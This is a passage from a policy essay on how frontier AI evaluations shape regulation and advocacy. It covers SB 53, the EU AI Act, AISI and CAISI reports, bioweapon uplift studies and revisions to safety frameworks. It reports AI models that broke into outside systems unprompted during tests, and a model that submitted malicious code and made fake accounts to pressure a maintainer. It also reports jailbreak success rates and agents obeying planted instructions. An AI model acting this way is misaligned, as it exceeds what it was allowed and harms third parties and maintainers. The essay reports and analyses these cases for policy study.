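*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside government can catch a mistake. The order's wording leaves the director's role unclear. Several agencies develop the benchmark, and the director makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, designating a model or, as the federation reads it, both.

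The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take extra time and money.

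These centres would probably be good at catching technical errors, such as a benchmark that a model can pass by luck. They would be less independent on policy, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres named in the proposal. They might hesitate to tell it that its threshold was too low or too high. Since the benchmark would stay classified, the public would also have to trust a second organisation that it couldn't check. Still, two expert groups are more likely than one to notice a bad test.

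### California makes companies keep their word

California's SB 53 leaves developers to run the tests and set the thresholds. It took effect on January 1, 2026, after an expert report that the governor had commissioned. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

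This law penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, but it does not block a release because of any evaluation score. If a company's framework calls for a safeguard at a certain level of capability, and a model reaches that level in the company's tests, releasing the model without the safeguard may be illegal.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do about the capability result, and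 neither needed to dispute the result itself. Because SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write those frameworks vaguely.

The fine is also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity probably matters more to such a company than the fine.

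SB 53 may miss important models too. De Mooy warns that a computing threshold works as a first screen but is a poor definition of risk, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall outside the law's definition, however well they did on a dangerous capability test. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway, apparently by choice.

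### Europe can check the answer

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the Act should cover many of the models that SB 53 misses.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what levels of risk they would accept, and they send the Commission's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't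 find anyone suitable.

Companies still choose their own acceptable levels under the code, much as they do in California, but a European official reads the full report and can question it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release.

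The Commission is therefore the closest match to the regulator in the earlier example, which counted harm to strangers and so would have stopped a release that the developer preferred. No one yet knows whether the Commission will ever stop a release, since its powers were only four months old in December 2026. It also has to notice weak elicitation or a badly chosen task in reports written by a company that knows far more about the model than it does.

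### Three proposals in Congress

American lawmakers spent the autumn of 2026 drafting legislation stronger than the executive order. By December 4 there were three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

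Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would largely reverse the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test would become a reason to delay release. Many recent results have been inconclusive, so whether the law requires approval could matter more than any improvement in the tests.

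The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These evaluators could see internal models months before release, which the executive order doesn't guarantee. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. AISI's first Mythos results were out of date in about one month, so any specific test or threshold written into such a law would probably need replacing before it took effect.

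### What AISI's findings have changed in Britain

AISI can't order a company to do anything, so its influence on British policy depends on others choosing to act. The clearest documented uses of its work are in the letters described earlier, in which two ministers and an Ofcom executive pointed businesses to its tests of Mythos Preview.

The letters repeated long-standing advice, and AISI also directed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme from 2014. So the finding seems to have changed how urgently ministers gave the advice and whom they addressed, but not what they recommended. It may also have persuaded some companies to act, though the letters alone are not evidence of that.

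It is harder to find a British law, budget or duty that exists because of an AISI result. The government introduced the obvious candidate, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in November 2025, five months before AISI tested Mythos Preview. The test result therefore can't explain why ministers proposed the bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, though it could have helped the bill's supporters later.

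AISI's results have clearly affected its own testing. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it planned harder ones with active monitoring. In April the model had failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned readers not to infer that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on ordinary computer systems first. The warning was justified, as a newer version had finished the range by May. AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had in April. A minister who had assumed that the April results applied to only one company's model, or had taken them as reassurance about power stations, would have been wrong within weeks.

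This suggests that AISI's main effect may be on what officials expect, which is the slow kind of influence Weiss described. That influence would be real but very hard to document, and the institute could easily exaggerate it.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

In the summer of 2026, evaluations also affected policy in an unplanned way. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had broken into outside systems on three occasions (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

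AISI also had an incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had the same model.

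These accidents provided evidence that the planned tests had not. AISI's simulated network in April had no defenders, whereas the break-ins showed that models could get into the systems of at least some real companies, and would do so without being asked. A break-in is also easier for a politician to understand than a score on a 32-step simulation. But a handful of accidents can't show how often such behaviour occurs, and companies may not have noticed or reported every case.

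Officials finished the White House framework weeks after the break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it was not a response to them, because Trump's June 2 order had already set the deadline before OpenAI disclosed anything. The SAFE AI Act is more plausibly a response, since it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which closely describes the Hugging Face break-in. That evidence is only circumstantial, however, and lawyers were proposing liability for AI developers years before the incident.

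The European response is better documented. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. So one of the first uses of the Commission's new powers may be to investigate how companies run evaluations, rather than what the evaluations found. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing. If they are right, the EU requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities but can't penalise them under the same law when a test gets out of control.

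## When do evaluations serve as advocacy?

Advocates can usually make their case without falsifying test results, by choosing which test to run and under what conditions, which finding to put first, and when to publish. Careful evaluators have to make the same choices. On July 23, 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that shows how much can depend on these choices.

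The testers' main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best models at cyberattacks. According to NIST, its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

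The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed US models, which ordinary criminals can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights within four days.

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, one step further than the second-best model had reached in April. The testers could therefore just as truthfully have opened by saying that anyone would soon be able to download a model capable of taking over a small, weakly defended network.

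The timing was convenient for the White House. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that week that the president faced demands to respond to Chinese models, which many companies preferred because they were cheaper. But the timing is poor evidence of a motive, because defenders most needed the information in the days before the weights were released. The testers also published the limits of their work, which a determined advocate might have left out.

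### What the field rewards

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, Anton Leicht supports using evaluations in policy but expects the incentives around them to damage their credibility. He identifies four problems.

The first is money, since many prominent evaluators get funding from the same sources as the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Opponents can say that these groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it. He thinks evaluators should sell technical services and leave the campaigning to others, though a company that sells tests has its own reasons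 to please customers.

A foundation worried about AI would naturally pay both for tests and for people who want to act on them. This shared funding makes it more likely that nobody in the group will look hard for a flaw in an alarming result, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

Leicht's second problem is that evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic findings. A story about a frightening new ability attracts almost as much attention if the model shows it 1% of the time as if it shows it 50% of the time, so evaluators gain little from measuring the difference. Developers can also benefit from findings that look like criticism of their products, because a model that could help a hacker must also be good at programming. They can promote such findings in their system cards or give evaluators the kind of access that produces them.

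Third, people on each side of the debate see what they expected to see. Leicht compares this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck. Suppose testers report that a model schemed against its user after they strongly instructed it to pursue a goal. People who already worried about scheming will say that the model can scheme, while sceptics will say that the testers told it to. Leicht thinks both readings can be too simple, and that they make it hard to agree on a legal threshold. He would like evaluators to focus more on what models tend to do unprompted and, for misuse, on how much harm the model's help would add.

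The last problem Leicht raises is that people are getting used to alarming results that change nothing. If the results show serious danger now, he argues, evaluators should be publicly demanding that companies stop. If they are only early signs of what later models may do, the dramatic publicity is misleading. In either case, when a model causes no visible harm, sceptics can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm. Leicht proposes that somebody, not necessarily the evaluator, should attach a recommendation to each result, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and say whether the concern is about this model or future ones.

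That dilemma leaves out results that justify a modest precaution but not a halt, as with the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Uneventful releases are also weaker evidence than sceptics suggest, though unfortunately few politicians will work this out. If evaluators are right that each of ten releases carries a 5% chance of disaster, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten will cause one. Someone who started out undecided between that view and the view that there is no risk should still give the evaluators a 37% chance of being right after ten uneventful releases.

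Leicht complained that no jurisdiction made release depend on test results. That is also less true now that the European Commission can restrict a model, though the habit he describes may continue despite the change in the law.

### Chatbots and biological weapons, 2023–2024

Most of these problems appeared in the dispute over whether language models help people make biological weapons. In June 2023, Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. In October, another team that included Esvelt reported on a hackathon where participants asked Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original model mostly refused, but a version without its safeguards gave some participants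 nearly all the key information.

Neither study included a group that had only the internet, so neither could measure what the chatbots added.

Politicians were hearing similar warnings. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts, and that AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon within two to three years. Anthropic published little of the underlying data. The Washington Post reported that at a closed Senate forum in September, the campaigner Tristan Harris said his team had stripped Llama 2's safeguards for $800 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that the information was already online. Harris's demonstration also lacked a comparison with what people could find online without the model, so it couldn't settle whether Zuckerberg was right.

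President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order cited no study, so it is unclear whether any of these results influenced it.

In November, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the biological evidence that one policy paper had cited for restricting open models. The essay, *Propaganda or Science*, traced much of that evidence to the MIT exercise and to Anthropic's unpublished work, and noted that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded many of the groups involved. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the methodological complaint more formally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that studies should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what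 people can already do with existing tools.

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model. At RAND, an American research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three plan a biological attack, each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and half of the participants could use GPT-4. Later studies, including Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 and the two that CSIS cites, used stronger models.

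| Study | Internet-only group? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT class (2023) | No | Chatbots named four pathogens within an hour |
| Llama 2 hackathon (2023) | No | Some participants got nearly all the key information |
| RAND (2024) | Yes | No statistically significant difference in the quality of plans |
| OpenAI (2024) | Yes | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant |
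| Anthropic, Opus 4 (2025) | Yes | Average score of 63% for a written plan, against 25% |
| Virus-recovery protocol, cited by CSIS | Yes | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Laboratory trial, cited by CSIS | Yes | No significant effect on the whole task |

The later results support the early warnings about written plans, but not yet those about laboratory work. They don't strengthen the 2023 evidence. The MIT exercise was a poor reason to restrict open models, though it did justify running a proper trial.

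People who wanted to reassure the public overstated their evidence too. RAND announced its January findings under the title "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". A small study can't establish that by finding no significant difference. Three months earlier, the Guardian had reported interim findings from the same project under a headline about chatbots helping to plan bioweapon attacks, although RAND had said it didn't yet know whether chatbots offered any help beyond what was already on the internet.

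OpenAI's data could be read in two ways. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Because it had made many comparisons, it set a stricter standard for each to avoid being misled by chance. With ten comparisons, for instance, this kind of correction lowers the usual 5% limit for a false alarm to 0.5%. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too severe for a safety study, and that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without it. Marcus had a point about safety studies, but researchers who pick the one significant result out of many will find something alarming in almost any dataset.

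The demand for a comparison reached policy in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, used the idea of marginal risk in its report on open-weight models. The agency concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

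Government tests can become advocacy as well. In September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave the main results:

- The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
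- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them from their task.
- With a common technique for getting round safeguards, that DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

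Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the same release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's disclaimer that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and its warning that the measurements had known limitations.

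The release also overstated one of its findings. It said DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the evidence was that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. And it treated weakness at cyber tasks as a shortcoming, although a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous in that respect.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. Hartford makes open models and so has an interest in the argument, but he is right that the results don't prove sabotage. They are evidence that the model obeys instructions planted by a stranger, which can harm its user even if its developer meant well.

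CAISI's later reports were more even-handed. In December 2025, it described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model so far, and quoted no politician. It reported heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. It stressed that the model lagged behind leading US models, but in CAISI's scores the model came first on one mathematics test, with 93.1% against 91.8% for GPT-5. The summary left out this result, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

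CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much results depend on the choice of benchmarks. The model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which the model did well. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive US model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that didn't support Lutnick's case.

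CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and found that its cyber abilities matched those of a US model released four months earlier. CAISI called the model's safeguards "mixed" and noted that they might resist hijacking better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute independently estimated that the model was four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The agreement between the two institutes makes CAISI's figures harder to dismiss as politics, although the institutes work together.

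Chinese developers also have an interest in the comparison. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations contrasted that claim with the joint US-UK assessment in the think tank's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Testing such claims is one of the most useful things a government tester can do, because few buyers could check Moonshot's figures themselves. But if an agency must publish its tests of one country's models and may keep other tests private, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every test is fair.

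By September 2026, the argument had changed from the weakness of Chinese models to their strength. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported tests by Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers acknowledged that the model could also help defenders. Zhipu had published the model's cyber scores itself and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the launch gave both sides of the debate over open weights more credibility.

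In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used these findings to argue for quick action. The chairmen's foreword compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. It cited NIST's finding that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and attributed the comparison with Claude Mythos Preview to "an American frontier AI developer", without naming Anthropic. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas. By their own dates, however, GLM-5.3 had matched a model announced five months earlier, so the gap had barely narrowed.

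American officials and legislators have used both weak and strong results as reasons to avoid Chinese models. These positions may be consistent, since the models improved a lot in a year and a model can be a poor choice for companies but still useful to criminals. But their argument would be more convincing if they had said beforehand what result would make them less worried.

### Asking for more evidence

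Advocates can also cite a lack of evidence. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to reject SB 1047, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill. Casper and colleagues collect several such statements and argue that asking for too much evidence makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a technology can appear safe until its first disaster.

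Casper and colleagues' answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders test their systems. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules.

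One article they criticized, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones too vague and noted that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but those ties don't refute the article, just as Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't refute the biological studies.

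An expanded group of 20 authors published a successor in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said its main idea was to use policy to produce evidence faster, and conceded that people had used demands for evidence to "stymie governance" in the past. The paper's proposals include incentives for companies to let outsiders test models before release, publication of the results and of how much time and access the testers had, and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

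The two sides now largely agree on these points, but they still differ on how far to compel companies. The *Science* paper discusses incentives for outside testing, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it. Neither specifies how much evidence a ban would need. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of registration rules "practically negligible", which is probably true for a giant company but less certain for a small one.

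Newsom's later conduct suggests his request for evidence was more than a delaying tactic. He commissioned an expert report, led by three people who also signed the *Science* paper, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which is mostly process regulation.

### When it is fair to argue from a test

Campaigners, companies and ministers are entitled to use evidence for their side, and tests would have little influence if nobody did. Harris was open about wanting action on AI, and Lutnick about wanting American companies to win, so neither was a stealth advocate in Pielke's sense, and their audiences could take those aims into account. An audience can't easily correct for a missing comparison group, an omitted result, or a conclusion that the test could never support.

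A practical check is whether the claim would still seem sound if the audience read the whole study. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek trailed the best US models would, because DeepSeek scored lower on almost every benchmark. The claim that DeepSeek cost more than comparable US models would look much weaker, and so would RAND's title. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 mostly passes too, but readers of the House foreword needed to know that the warning came from a competitor.

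The same applies to people who ask for more evidence. A trial of laboratory work would need roughly 900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. It is reasonable to ask for that trial before restricting models if the person asking would help pay for it and accept the result. But the trial might take a year, and by then companies would have released better models. Someone who then dismisses the result because it is about old models, and asks for another trial, can keep postponing restrictions indefinitely.

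## When do evaluations justify decisions already made?

A company that has already decided to release a model can still gain from testing it, because the test shows customers, regulators and perhaps a court that the company was careful. Scholars of accounting and organisations described this use of inspections decades before AI evaluations existed.

### Rituals and rules on display

Michael Power, an accounting lecturer at the London School of Economics, argued in a 1994 pamphlet that Britain was going through an "audit explosion". Auditors can't easily measure how good a hospital's or university's work is, so they tend to check that the institution has a system of controls and follows it. An organisation can then pass by keeping excellent records of mediocre work. Power later called such checks "rituals of verification", which comfort people whether or not they uncover anything.

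The idea spread far beyond accounting. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, grants that Power's work had extraordinary success for an academic paper about audit, though her title shows that she rejects its thesis. In an article for The Independent, Power wrote that rigorous audits were often necessary, because public bodies and businesses tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. But he objected to a narrow kind of audit that displaced other ways of holding people to account.

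Officials who enforce California's SB 53 do something like this narrow audit. They check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework can pass every time.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explained why organisations adopt such procedures. Some become so widely accepted that any respectable organisation needs them, as happened with personnel departments and research units. Meyer and Rowan called the rules behind these procedures "myths", meaning that people take them for granted as the proper way to work, whatever their effect on results. An organisation that adopts them gains support and is more likely to survive. Using an accepted technique also "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

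Meyer and Rowan argued that when an accepted procedure gets in the way of the actual work, organisations decouple the two by keeping the formal rules on display while staff do the job in some other way. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders assume good faith and avoid looking too closely. The argument was a theory, published with suggestions for testing it, so it isn't evidence that any AI company behaves this way.

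A developer whose test results did not affect its decisions would publish a framework, run every test in it and release each model on the date its sales staff wanted. It would look to outsiders much like a developer whose models kept passing the tests.

A company's written rules are the easiest thing for outsiders to examine, but they are a poor guide to its behaviour. Coggins and Saeri (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that the framework called for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and allowed the chief executive to deploy very dangerous models. Yet OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, so it was stricter in practice than on paper at least once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the documents at face value, acknowledges that this may underrate companies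 with good practices but little documentation, and overrate those that make detailed promises and break them. A loose rule is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, though it does mean that nothing on paper would stop the company from becoming careless.

### Borrowing the authority of standards

Companies gain most from a procedure that people already trust, and people have long trusted technical standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI evaluations benefit from this trust without having earned it.

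NIST defines a documentary standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has formal votes, balanced representation of interests and rules for handling objections. In other industries, people usually agree on a standard first and then test whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI developers reverse this order by publishing tests before anyone has agreed on what a safe model is, and that companies and officials then talk about the tests as if they were standards.

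This moves authority to AI companies in two steps. People accept a company's test as a neutral, expert measure of safety, and then accept the company as an expert on whatever the test covers. For example, OpenAI's safety work covers child safety, bias and election misinformation, although knowing how to build models doesn't make someone an expert on elections. As a result, specialists in consumer protection, civil rights and privacy lose influence. The company also still chooses the test, because new benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement about which to use for what.

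Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on how companies and governments describe evaluations. These descriptions are good evidence that companies claim this authority, but not good evidence of how often officials accept the claim. One of their examples is also doubtful. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Dario Amodei said that testing was much less developed for AI than for cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei wanted the money so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", which is at least as consistent with wanting regulation.

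Their argument is more convincing about thresholds. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, so the company whose conduct is in question decides how much risk everyone else should tolerate. Biologists can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but neither they nor the company's engineers have any special right to decide how much help is too much.

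Companies and officials can also stretch a result beyond what it supports. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can be used to justify deploying a model even when they miss the failures that matter most. It calls this "evaluation deception", an unfortunate name because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test of single questions but comply with one in a long conversation.

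Abdu and Jacobs want people to agree on standards before they design tests, and they want specialists in each kind of harm and the people AI affects to have a say. They don't expect this to remove politics. Companies have captured standards too, sometimes by pressing for rules complicated enough to keep smaller competitors out.

Speed is another difficulty, because a full consensus can take years and test results can go out of date within weeks. Around the 1980s, groups of private firms began to make standards faster by leaving out most other interests, a shortcut that Abdu and Jacobs dislike in AI. A consensus standard could still settle matters that change more slowly, such as how much risk is tolerable, and leave testers free to replace the tasks. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, partly does this, but its signatories still choose their own acceptable levels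 of risk.

### How developers revise their promises

Companies keep rewriting the promises in their frameworks. If the frameworks were only for show, companies could leave strict promises in place and ignore them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this rewriting a reader could learn about from the companies themselves.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across their 12 pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a list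 of changes or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that the developer's account did not fully identify | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes that the account did not mention even in general terms | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 | 75% |
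| Weakened, removed or relocated commitments that the account did not fully identify | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments that the account did not fully identify | 28 of 54 | 52% |

Only the 75% figure includes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

Some of the changes were important. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause scaling, delay deployment or both if its safety procedures fell behind its models. The second version replaced this with a commitment to act promptly to reduce the interim risk. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. It then dropped the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

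Other weakenings were quite open. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in 2026 and explained why at length. It is also the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, though it didn't publish one for that revision, its largest.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them, weakenings make up only about 48% of all material changes. The figure also counts as weakenings 54 changes that went in both directions, and excluding those lowers it from 75% to 70%. These percentages also give every change equal weight, although losing one promise to pause might matter more than gaining ten promises to write reports.

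Developers failed to mention 33% of weakenings even in general terms, about the same as the 30% of strengthenings they left out. However, they described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings.

The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 turned up one error, and later re-examined every row on which further runs of the model disagreed. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the developer had announced them, where agreement was about 0.6 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote many of the commitments, but there is no obvious sign that the coding favored Anthropic.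 Without Anthropic's revisions, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 67%.

Zhu thinks the pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, because an organisation that displays its rules to outsiders will talk more about the rules it adds than the ones it loosens. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. But the study compares the rules with the companies' descriptions of them, whereas Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between rules and actual work. The loosening is even some evidence that the rules aren't pure ritual, since a company that ignored its promises would have little reason to weaken them, at least until laws such as SB 53 penalised broken promises. Still, a company can keep the reputation it earned with a strict promise after quietly replacing that promise with a weaker one.

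California already requires developers to justify revisions to their frameworks within 30 days, and the EU's code requires them to explain how and why the framework changed. Developers failed to fully identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, but with three revisions before and five after, these figures are weak evidence about the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take little effort and would let readers see when a company had moved a threshold that its next model might cross.

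### Who has to prove what

Some of the harshest critics of evaluations are campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI, who argue that evaluators make companies look supervised when nobody is really supervising them.

Critics complain that no rule requires a company to act on a bad result. This was close to true in 2024, but the European and Californian laws now give some results legal consequences. Companies have also changed some decisions voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the European Commission hasn't yet restricted a model over a capability result, so the critics are still right that companies have mostly chosen whether to act.

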